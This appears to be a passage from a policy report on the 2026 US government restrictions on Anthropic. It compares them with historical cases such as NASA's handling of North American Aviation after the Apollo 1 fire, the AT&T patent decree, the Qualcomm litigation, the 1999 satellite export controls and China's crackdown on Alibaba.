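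China can still gain from models that earn little. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. A customer that has spent months adapting Qwen to hospital records is unlikely to start again with Claude, even after the Commerce Department has withdrawn its letter. If the order pushed even a few large foreign customers to adapt Chinese models, its effect could last far longer than 18 days. But the cycle was already running when Luong described it in March, and low prices were already bringing in new users.

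## Whether the space race supports either side

The record since February covers less than a year, which is too short to show how a restriction affects a long technological contest. The space race with the Soviet Union was a long contest that has ended. The United States reached the Moon first, and during the race it restricted some of its own leading companies and experts. The White House has compared AI with the space race, but it did so before the dispute with Anthropic and to make a different point.

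### Who compares AI with the space race

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 and called it a "roadmap to win the race". In the introduction, several senior officials wrote that "just like we won the space race", the United States and its allies must win this one, The Hill reported. Outside observers told the newspaper much the same, though some preferred to call it an arms race.

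The officials wanted to explain why Washington should help AI companies build quickly. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) described the plan as an aggressive, low-regulation strategy that boosted big technology companies. Ball, the plan's main drafter, later became a leading critic of the designation. But the introduction carries other officials' names, and his criticism doesn't depend on the space race.

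Nobody on either side seems to have published an argument applying the space race to the treatment of Anthropic. Writers on the dispute chose other comparisons. Quartz wrote about an arms race, and Minevich about Lockheed. Polonis (2026), in *Explosive Pentagon Contracts*, used the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a government contract gone wrong. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* used the atomic bomb, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) compared the June order with earlier export controls.

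The closest source is a forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*. It starts from Anthropic's description of some of its security goals as "moonshot" projects, then uses Apollo, the American Moon program, to argue for rigorous safety testing under competitive pressure. That lesson is about engineering, not how the Pentagon should treat a supplier. But NASA, the American space agency, did have to decide how to treat a supplier it was unhappy with, and it left good records.

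### NASA's complaints about North American Aviation

North American Aviation, a California company, won the contract for the Apollo spacecraft in 1961. NASA's evaluation board had preferred the Martin Company, but NASA's administrator, James Webb, and three assistants overruled it. Webb admitted this to a Senate committee in 1967, according to Time's *Space*, and explained that North American had more space experience and had estimated costs 30% to 40% lower. The company also supplied parts including the second stage of the Moon rocket and the F-1 and J-2 engines, according to the record of another U.S. Senate hearing that year.

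By late 1965 both the spacecraft and the rocket stage were behind schedule and over budget. General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, sent a team to examine the company for two weeks. His *Phillips Report* (1965) found that deliveries of the first flight stages had slipped by more than a year and that the estimated cost of the ten-stage program had more than tripled. He thought the company's space division would do better work with fewer employees. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wrote to the company's president, Leland Atwood, that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met".

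NASA's remedies were mild by comparison. Phillips wrote that it was "not NASA's intent to dictate solutions", and he let the company decide how to reorganize, provided it met its contract requirements. His main threat was to make a follow-on contract for the spacecraft depend on performance and to delay a new incentive contract for the rocket stage until the company had that work under control. He wanted a written response by the end of January and a second visit in the spring.

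NASA was sometimes less restrained. In 1967 Time reported that NASA forced the company to cut 3,000 employees and sent extra inspectors to check its workmanship after it ran $250 million over budget in one year. The pressure may have helped. When Phillips returned in April 1966, he told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*.

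The public knew nothing about the review. Even Webb was apparently unaware of it until after the Apollo 1 fire, and he then refused to discuss it in open session because that would hamper NASA's relationship with the company. Members of Congress were furious. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that the report had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had failed to keep Congress fully informed, as the law required. Secrecy protected North American from the kind of panic Hegseth's post caused among Anthropic's customers, but it also kept lawmakers from learning that a program they were funding was in trouble.

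### What NASA changed after the Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts inside a spacecraft built by North American Aviation. NASA could have dropped the company with unusually little legal difficulty. Its contract had expired in December, and *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft (copied on Apollo Explorer), describes their legal relationship that January as in some doubt.

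NASA kept North American but gave it less of the work and supervised it more closely. Boeing was contracted to monitor the contractors, and General Electric took on a larger role in analysis and ground support. Webb testified that North American's share of Apollo was shrinking and that a third company would make custom modifications to its standard spacecraft. North American's negotiators conceded that the company could expect no incentive fee for the spacecraft that burned. The company also agreed not to charge for changes resulting from the fire, although NASA would still pay for other improvements.

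North American made one major change itself, replacing Harrison Storms, the head of its space division, with William Bergen. Bergen was a recent arrival who had once been president of Martin, the company that lost the contract in 1961 (Time, *Corporations*).

Some of the supervision may have been for show. Boeing's oversight contract cost $73 million in one year, and according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, many employees at the Florida launch center saw it as a public relations scheme to persuade Congress that NASA cared about safety. Mueller later estimated that the fire added $410 million to Apollo's direct costs, mostly for modifying the spacecraft, and delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. Landis's *50 Years After the Eagle Landed* puts the whole program's cost at $25.4 billion, so the fire accounted for roughly 1.6% of it. North American built the command module for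 the July 1969 Moon landing, and Grumman built the lander.

Anthropic's supporters could fairly cite NASA's treatment of North American as a model for disciplining a company the country needs. After three deaths, NASA tied its penalties to North American's work and did not tell other contractors to stop dealing with the company. The Pentagon's supporters could answer that the government put its leading space contractor under much closer control in the middle of a race and still won. They could add that North American never claimed a say in how NASA used the spacecraft.

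The two companies had nearly opposite problems, though. North American was a willing supplier whose work was poor. Anthropic's government customers were happy with Claude, but the company refused a contract term, and more inspections would not have resolved that. NASA also had a practical reason to be lenient, because an improved version of the spacecraft was already well along in manufacturing and a new contractor would probably have missed President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. In 2026 the Pentagon could get another frontier model much faster than NASA could have got another spacecraft.

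The Moon landing also doesn't prove that closer supervision worked. By NASA's own account, North American had already stopped the rise in costs and made progress on deliveries by the end of 1966, before the fire. NASA was also partly at fault for the fire, since it had approved a design that locked the crew into a capsule full of pure oxygen and flammable materials.

### AT&T and the Communications Satellite Act

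Congress dealt with a much more powerful company in 1962. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, including nearly all long-distance service. On July 10, NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that AT&T had designed and paid for. AT&T also reimbursed NASA for the launch. Telstar soon carried live television across the Atlantic.

Less than two months later, Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act. It gave the American part of a future international satellite system to a new private corporation, later known as Comsat. AT&T and other communications companies could together own up to half the shares, and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

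Much of the debate in Congress was about whether a company that dominated telephones should dominate satellites as well. Congress was not punishing AT&T for anything it had said or refused to do, and the House had passed its version of the bill in May, before Telstar flew. A group of liberal senators led by Estes Kefauver thought the bill far too generous to AT&T and wanted the government to own the system. They filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off debate, which it had not done since 1927. AT&T then became Comsat's largest shareholder, with more than a quarter of the stock. The Act did stop AT&T from running the system by itself, but it is debatable whether it restricted the company very much.

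In April 1965, Comsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, which Hughes Aircraft had built. Telstar moved across the sky, so ground stations had to follow it and could use it to link the two continents for only about 20 minutes at a time. Early Bird orbited high enough to keep pace with the Earth's rotation, so it stayed above the same point on the equator and could work all day. AT&T had been planning a network of dozens of satellites like Telstar.

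Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that American leadership doesn't depend on one company. Congress kept AT&T, which had the most impressive satellite, from controlling the satellite system, and Hughes, another American company, supplied a better satellite. But NASA had hired Hughes to develop its design in 1961, a year before Congress acted, and AT&T might have adopted that design anyway once it worked.

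The Act also differs from the Pentagon's designation in ways that support the case for general rules. Congress debated it in public for months, and AT&T knew it could still own part of Comsat and keep its telephone business. The Act didn't require AT&T's customers to stop doing business with it. Defenders of the designation who cite Comsat are therefore citing a measure closer to the legislation Schneier and Sanders propose than to anything Hegseth did.

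We can't learn from the Act whether a restriction helps a foreign rival, because the Soviet Union hardly competed with Comsat for business. It launched a successful communications satellite in April 1965, the same month as Early Bird, but used its system mainly to reach its own territory. If Comsat had started two years late, Western telephone companies would probably have waited or kept using undersea cables. By contrast, a bank that can't get Claude today can download a Chinese model the same day.

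### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

The case of Qian Xuesen most directly supports the critics. He came from China to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the American military, and questioned captured German rocket engineers in 1945. In 1950 the government stripped him of his security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

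When Qian then tried to leave for China, officials stopped him, detained him for about two weeks and restricted his movements for five years, partly so that his knowledge of American rocketry would go out of date. The government let him go in 1955, during talks with Beijing over Americans held in China. The next year he took charge of China's new missile research academy, and he led the country's missile work for much of the time after that. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States ever did.

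Officials considered Qian too dangerous to employ but too valuable to release. Ball and Hammond saw the same contradiction in Hegseth's two threats against Anthropic. In Qian's case, the contradiction also hurt the United States, because the government gave up his work in 1950 and then failed to keep it from China.

Qian's story is more relevant to the export order than to the Pentagon's designation, because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A researcher who expected such a rule to last might reasonably look for work in another country, and some of the best would have offers from China. The order lasted eighteen days, which was probably too short to make many people move. But if a few did leave, the damage would take years to appear. Sixteen years passed between the loss of Qian's clearance and the 1966 nuclear missile test, so nothing measured in 2026 could rule out a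 similar mistake.

It is hard to say how much Qian himself changed. China's first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet engineers helped until Moscow withdrew them that year. China would surely have built missiles without him, only later. He might also have eventually returned to China even if nobody had accused him of anything.

Qian Xuesen's departure did little visible harm to the American space program, which reached the Moon without him. China gained much more than the United States lost, but only because Qian moved there, and Anthropic is very unlikely to move to China.

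### Who paid and what counted as winning

All three cases come from a race that the government largely ran, choosing the goal, paying for the work and serving as its main customer. Telstar was an exception, though AT&T still needed a NASA rocket. AI companies mostly choose their own goals and raise their own money. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Landis puts the cost of Apollo at $153 billion in 2019 dollars. After a rough adjustment for inflation, the four companies' spending in that one year was over one and a half times the cost of the entire Moon program.

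In July 2026 President Trump said AI data centers and big technology companies must "pay their own way" for their electricity, according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

The difference in funding gave NASA much more leverage as a customer than the Pentagon had. Mueller told Atwood that the two Apollo projects made up 98% of the business of North American's space division, while Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth well under 1% of its revenue in 2026. NASA could get a great deal of obedience by hinting that the next contract might be smaller. The Pentagon's weaker position may help explain why Hegseth threatened Anthropic's business with other companies. It doesn't justify the threat, but the mild methods NASA used in 1965 would probably have failed in 2026.

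The same figures show that the narrow exclusion is less dangerous to the country. If NASA had dropped North American, the spacecraft division would have collapsed and much of its expertise might have scattered, whereas Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Even the space industry no longer works as it did in the 1960s. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organization, points out that today's space companies, unlike the Apollo contractors, are pursuing commercial markets beyond NASA's immediate needs (FDD 2026). SpaceX, which is building a lunar lander for NASA and also owns xAI, would be a better comparison for Anthropic than North American Aviation.

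The other big difference is that the race to the Moon had a clear finish. Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before 1970, and television viewers could see when NASA had done it. For AI, the Action Plan's introduction says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. Having the largest ecosystem is a matter of market share and could change every year. Trump was vaguer when he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", as quoted in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). Phenomenal World questions whether the competition is mainly about technical superiority and describes the two countries as competing to build rival systems for making money from AI. Ding and others question more broadly whether a lead in AI would decide anything.

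The effect of a delay is much harder to judge in a race with no finish line. The Apollo 1 fire set the Moon program back by about 18 months, but the Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in both of its 1969 launches before the American landing, so the delay didn't change who got there first. The best Chinese AI models are only some months behind the American ones. An 18-month delay to every American company would be several times longer than that lead and would erase it, at least until the companies caught up again. Apollo is therefore poor evidence that the United States could keep its lead through a long interruption in AI. It is not much better as evidence that a short interruption would lose the race, because a country that falls behind in AI can keep competing, whereas nobody else could be first on the Moon after July 1969.

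### Mobilization and prestige

People who like the comparison could reply that this takes it too literally. The Action Plan uses it to describe a country that sets itself a hard task and wants the world to see it succeed, and doesn't propose copying NASA's contracts. Kennedy's own motives fit this reading. A National Defense University case study describes his turn to space as an attempt to even the score after several early failures, when neither he nor the public had shown much enthusiasm for space.

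I think this is a fair reading of the sentence in the plan, but it doesn't settle anything about Anthropic. People who want the country to mobilize can conclude either that Anthropic should have dropped its two limits and joined in, or that a government shouldn't blacklist one of its best companies during a national effort. NASA got its contractors to cooperate mainly by paying them, so the history doesn't support the idea that companies owed the government their work on whatever terms it set.

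The critics' case is somewhat stronger on prestige. If a large part of the purpose is to impress other countries, a public feud does damage even when the military finds a good substitute, and Chinese commentators plainly enjoyed this one. NASA's secrecy about the Phillips review therefore looks wiser, at least for the period before Congress found out. But prestige also depends on results, and few foreigners will remember a contract dispute if American models stay ahead.

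The Action Plan also says that the United States "and its allies" must win. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude had little effect on the allies, but the export order took Mythos away from institutions in Japan and South Korea. Cutting them off is hard to reconcile with the officials' version of the space race. A closer precedent for the order came in 1999, thirty years after the Moon landing, when the United States tightened export controls on American satellites.

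## What happened when other leading technology firms were restricted

The satellite controls are one of four cases that show what can happen when a government restricts leading technology companies. The others are a 1956 settlement that made AT&T give away its patents, a lawsuit against the chip designer Qualcomm, and China's campaign against its own internet giants from 2020. In each case, people argued about how the restriction would affect the country as well as the company.

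### The national champion argument

Warnings that a restriction will hurt the country often rest on the national champion argument, the idea that a state should protect its leading company for the nation's sake. Khan (2024), then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attacked this view in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, describing it as the belief that "coddling our dominant firms is the path to maintaining global dominance".

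Khan recalled that in the 1970s the banker Walter Wriston asked what public good there was in "knocking IBM off". Europe and Japan were protecting their own leading companies at the time, but the United States sued IBM and AT&T. Khan credits those suits with fostering the personal computer and a revolution in telecommunications, while the protected foreign companies fell behind.

Her example, Boeing, shows how a champion can give a rival country influence over the government that favors it. Boeing became the only American maker of large airliners when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. China could then make its orders depend on American policy on Taiwan or technology exports.

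Khan was suing Amazon and Meta when she gave the speech, so she was also defending her own work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"* that the evidence on IBM and AT&T is contested. It also said she had ignored the economics of airliners, which have usually left room for only two makers in the world. IBM is a difficult example because the government dropped its suit against IBM in 1982, so any benefit came from the pressure of being sued and not from a court's remedy.

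Khan's speech applies only partly to Anthropic. She argued against shielding monopolies from competitors, and Anthropic is one of several competitors, so someone who agrees with her could still oppose the Pentagon's designation. Most critics of the designation weren't asking the government to favor Anthropic as a national champion, but their prediction about China, like the argument for national champions, relies on a link between one company's revenue and the nation's position.

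### AT&T's patents

In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. The Pentagon sided with AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs, the company's research arm, which had helped develop radar during World War II. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T, with the Pentagon's support, got the case frozen in 1952 by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked the company to suggest concessions "with no real injury" to itself.

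The January 1956 settlement kept AT&T intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and barred it from entering any business outside telecommunications. A House subcommittee later called the settlement "devoid of merit". Investors seem to have liked it, as AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, when the outline of a deal emerged.

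Wilson predicted that a breakup would harm the country, but the Pentagon helped prevent one, so the decree can't show whether he was right. It is still evidence of what happened when a leading company lost its exclusive rights to its inventions.

The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. To measure how much others built on these patents, Watzinger and colleagues counted the later patents that cited them. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on even when those patents are free to use, so citations still record follow-on work after the fee is gone. They compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents from before the lawsuit, because it might have changed what the company chose to patent. The final sample had 4,533 Bell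 patents and 70,180 others.

Until 1954, the two groups of patents received citations at almost the same rate. From 1955, the Bell patents received more. Between 1955 and 1960, the average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 it would have received without the decree. Across all the freed patents, that comes to roughly 940 extra citations in six years. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited the patents 32% more, and everyone else cited them 6% more.

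One of the study's checks makes it less likely that citations to Bell's patents rose simply because its fields were booming. General Electric, RCA and two other companies already had patent agreements with Bell, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they didn't start citing Bell's patents more. The study's estimate of the value created, up to $5.7 billion, is much less certain. It is an upper limit because it assumes that none of the citing inventions would have existed otherwise.

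The decree did little for the telephone equipment market, which it was meant to open. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, and the study found no increase in innovation in that market. In the peer-reviewed version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. The young chip industry was one of the beneficiaries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed independent chipmakers "to really get started".

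AT&T built somewhat less on its own patents after the decree, but the increase elsewhere was larger. It had little reason to cut research because regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, a protection Anthropic does not have.

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that the decree made Bell's technology available to everyone, while the 2026 restrictions did not require any sharing. The nearest equivalent to the decree would be a law forcing Anthropic to publish Claude's weights. Even that might not help the United States against China, because Chinese laboratories would surely download the weights on the first day. Foreign companies could use Bell's patents for free too, and the study counted inventions but did not measure the American lead over other countries.

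### Qualcomm and the contest over 5G

In 2019 the Pentagon defended another supplier, Qualcomm, which designs the modem chips that connect phones to mobile networks and owns patents that phone makers need. The FTC had sued Qualcomm in January 2017 over its "no license, no chips" policy. Phone makers could not buy Qualcomm's chips without first signing a separate patent licence, which required them to pay royalties even on phones that used a competitor's chips. In May 2019 a federal judge, Lucy Koh, ruled that Qualcomm had broken antitrust law. She ordered it to renegotiate licences without threatening to withhold chips, and to license its patents to rival chipmakers.

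The Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) asked an appeals court that July to suspend the order. Declarations from two officials were attached. Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, wrote that a loss of revenue would reduce Qualcomm's research, which could let China gain influence over the technical standards for 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks. She thought a measure that wrongly limited Qualcomm's leadership, "even in the short-term, could harm national security". Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, feared that no other American company would fill Qualcomm's role.

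Ball made almost the same argument about Anthropic in 2026, this time against the Pentagon. The Pentagon could answer that Qualcomm was a trusted supplier and had not refused a contract term. That might explain why Anthropic deserved worse treatment, but not why lost revenue would help China in Qualcomm's case and not in Anthropic's.

The FTC argued in its *Opposition of the Federal Trade Commission to Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) that the warning was unsupported. It said Koh's order still allowed Qualcomm to charge market prices for its chips and fair royalties for its patents, and neither official had shown that the order would reduce research. From 2015 to 2017 Qualcomm had spent $16.2 billion on research and $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It could therefore have absorbed a large loss without cutting research, if its shareholders had accepted smaller payouts. The FTC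 added that if national security required a subsidy for Qualcomm at the expense of its rivals and American consumers, that was a matter for the political process, not a judge.

Jorge Contreras, a law professor, objected in *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone as Trump Admin Turns on Case* (2019) that the argument implied the law should be "extra lenient" toward any American company with foreign competitors.

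The appeals court suspended the disputed parts of the order in August 2019, about three months after Koh issued it. Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Sweeping Injunction Against Qualcomm* (2020) notes that the two officials' declarations had supported Qualcomm's request. In August 2020 the court unanimously reversed Koh's ruling. In *FTC v. Qualcomm Inc*, Judge Callahan distinguished illegal anticompetitive behavior from very aggressive competition, which is legal. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* notes that the opinion doesn't explicitly cite the Justice Department's arguments. The FTC decided in March 2021 not to go to the Supreme Court, according to a chronology Qualcomm published.

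Qualcomm kept its licensing policy, so nobody found out whether Lord and Everett were right. The case shows that officials will make the national champion argument for a supplier they value, but it provides very little evidence about whether the argument is true.

Koh had found that Qualcomm's practices contributed to several competitors leaving the business. Her judgment no longer stands, but the general problem remains that a company with fewer domestic rivals is harder to replace and so has a stronger claim to protection, even if its own conduct drove those rivals out. Anthropic's claim is weaker than Qualcomm's was because the Pentagon had other American suppliers ready, and this is the main reason to doubt the comparison.

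### American satellites after 1999

The satellite controls lasted long enough to have visible effects. According to The Space Review, the State Department controlled all satellite exports until 1992, and responsibility then moved in stages toward the Commerce Department, which handles civilian goods with military uses. In the late 1990s Congress worried that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, and in 1999 it returned control of commercial satellite exports to the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons exports.

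By December 2000, industry and military experts were warning that the United States could lose its dominance of the satellite business. The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cited figures from a trade group that wanted looser rules. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives later estimates, as do an article in The Space Review and Breaking Defense.

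| Source | American share before the change | American share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% (2000) |
| CSIS | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% on average | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

The sources evidently count different things, since their starting figures differ by 20 points. But the share fell by more than 20 points in all of them.

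It is much less clear how much of this the controls caused. Via Satellite (2000) reported that worldwide revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so the whole business was shrinking. It said the controls' part in the decline might be impossible to measure. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed American companies' decisions to move production abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes a fall of 30 points in 2000 alone. Commercial satellites sell in small numbers, so a drop that sudden was probably due in part to the timing of a few large orders.

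The simplest explanation also fits poorly with the period before 1992, when American companies dominated the market even though the State Department handled licensing then too. Either officials applied the rules more strictly after 1999, or the rules did more damage once European manufacturers had become good enough to replace American ones, or both. The second possibility would matter more for AI.

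Buyers' behavior is better evidence that the controls had some effect. The Space Review found that after the change, Chinese operators bought no satellites covered by American export rules and chose European ones instead. European manufacturers also began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts that needed the State Department's permission. Nobody would have had a reason to sell such a product without the controls.

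Thales Alenia Space, the best-known seller of "ITAR-free" satellites, dropped the label in 2013 after learning that the American rules covered some of the satellites' parts. But in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), analysts and executives doubted that all the customers American manufacturers had lost would return, even if Congress relaxed the rules. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for the manufacturers, estimated that they lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

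The satellite case is the closest of the four to the June export order. In both, Washington feared that China would benefit from an American product and made that product harder for other foreigners to buy. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that the restrictions lasted for such different lengths of time. Most commercial satellites stayed under the arms rules until 2014, long enough for European companies to design products around those rules, whereas the export order lasted 18 days. AI customers can also change suppliers much faster than satellite operators, so they can leave and come back more easily.

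### China's campaign against Alibaba and Ant

In November 2020 Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, called off a $35 billion share sale under pressure from Chinese regulators. Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized the country's financial regulators days earlier. Also in November, officials drafted antimonopoly guidelines for online platforms. AVCJ (2021) reported that the final version took effect the day it came out in February 2021, less than three months after the draft. In April the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

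Some investors expected China's crackdown on its technology giants to help Chinese technology. In BloombergQuint's *China's Startups Hope Tech Crackdown Creates New Opportunities*, the investor Zhou Xiang said venture capitalists had been dropping deals because a giant like Alibaba might enter the same business, and that they would have less to fear with the giants under control.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, finds that the guidelines reduced entrepreneurship, at least at first. It compares 41 industries in which the large platforms had been active with 127 in which they hadn't, from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines, the number of monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the drop was in early funding, for companies with little to show yet.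 The paper attributes the drop to uncertainty about which business models regulators would allow. Founders who started companies were less likely to copy the big platforms. The peer-reviewed article, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, draws the same conclusion.

The platforms were large investors in young companies, so part of the drop may have come more directly from their own cutbacks. KrASIA's *Alibaba halves startup investment as Beijing steps up scrutiny* describes how Alibaba reduced its investment.

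The figures also don't measure how much investment China lost as a whole, because they compare two groups of Chinese industries. If each group received 100 investments a month and investors then moved 10 from the exposed group to the other, the exposed group would have 90 and the other 110. That is a relative fall of 18%, although the total hasn't changed. The researchers found no sign that the money had gone abroad, but it could have gone to other industries in China.

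Jude Blanchette, then a China specialist at CSIS, said Xi Jinping was happy to see capital leave consumer apps for areas he considered more important, according to Fortune (2021). Officials favored semiconductors, new materials and aeronautics. A Leiden University lecturer argued in DigiChina that Beijing's campaign wasn't really against technology, since it barely touched chips, robotics or biotechnology. Venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year. eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* puts the total at about a third of what American startups raised.

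The later success of Chinese AI is the best evidence that a country can punish its leading technology firms and still do well in the next technology. Alibaba released its first Qwen models in 2023, less than three years after Ant's failed share sale, and the Qwen models are now among the most downloaded in the world. DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, got its money from a Chinese hedge fund, so it didn't need the venture capital that had become scarce.

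The campaign may still have done harm. Officials were courting the platforms again by the time Qwen appeared. China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing 'Tech Crackdown'* describes a Shanghai policy that offered them help with financing, land and share listings. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese internet companies had been unusually cautious for two years, and China then had to catch up. It might have been less far behind without the campaign, but American chip controls had begun that October, and nobody has separated the two effects.

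The main reason to doubt this comparison is that Alibaba had no realistic way to fight its government in court. Anthropic won an injunction within a month, which may be why its investors stayed calmer than China's. Beijing also targeted a group of companies, while the Pentagon punished one. Still, the two governments' methods were alike in some ways. Ant's share sale collapsed days after Ma's speech, and Judge Lin found that American officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

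### What separates the cases

The four cases differ in whether the restriction spread a technology or withheld it, whether other domestic companies could take over, and whether companies could anticipate it. The last two rows of the table add the 2026 measures.

| Restriction | Access to the technology | Replacements at home | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T decree, 1956 | Opened to everyone | Many outside telephones, few within | High: AT&T proposed the main term |
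| Qualcomm order, 2019 | Would have opened to rival chipmakers | Few | Fairly high: a trial came first |
| Satellite controls, 1999 | Closed to foreigners without a licence | None free of the rules | Mixed: a public law, but individual licences |
| China's platform campaign, 2020 | Little changed | Many, but short of early funding | Low |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2026 | Closed to the military | OpenAI, Google and xAI | Low |
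| Export order, June 2026 | Two models withdrawn for up to 18 days | OpenAI and Google, with limits on GPT-5.6 | Very low |

The only measured gain came from the decree that spread a technology. Controls that blocked access to a technology while foreign competitors were ready to sell caused the clearest loss. China's case suggests that unexpected restrictions can do damage even when the technology stays available. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Qualcomm order was barely in force.

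By these standards, the most worrying part of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was its suddenness. Yet Anthropic had no trouble raising money afterwards, so fear did not deter its investors as it had deterred early investment in China. Such fear could still affect young companies, which have less money and fewer lawyers.

The export order would be more dangerous if Washington turned it into a permanent licence requirement for every frontier model. The limits on GPT-5.6 were a step in that direction. As with the satellite controls, foreign customers could not avoid such a requirement by choosing another American company. Their foreign alternative would often be Chinese, rather than European as it was with satellites.

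Two of the features also conflict. A general law is easier to predict than an order against one company, but, like Amodei's waiting periods, it restricts every American rival too. How much harm that does depends on what the law requires. An outside audit wouldn't stop a foreign bank from buying Claude, but a licence that took six months to get might.
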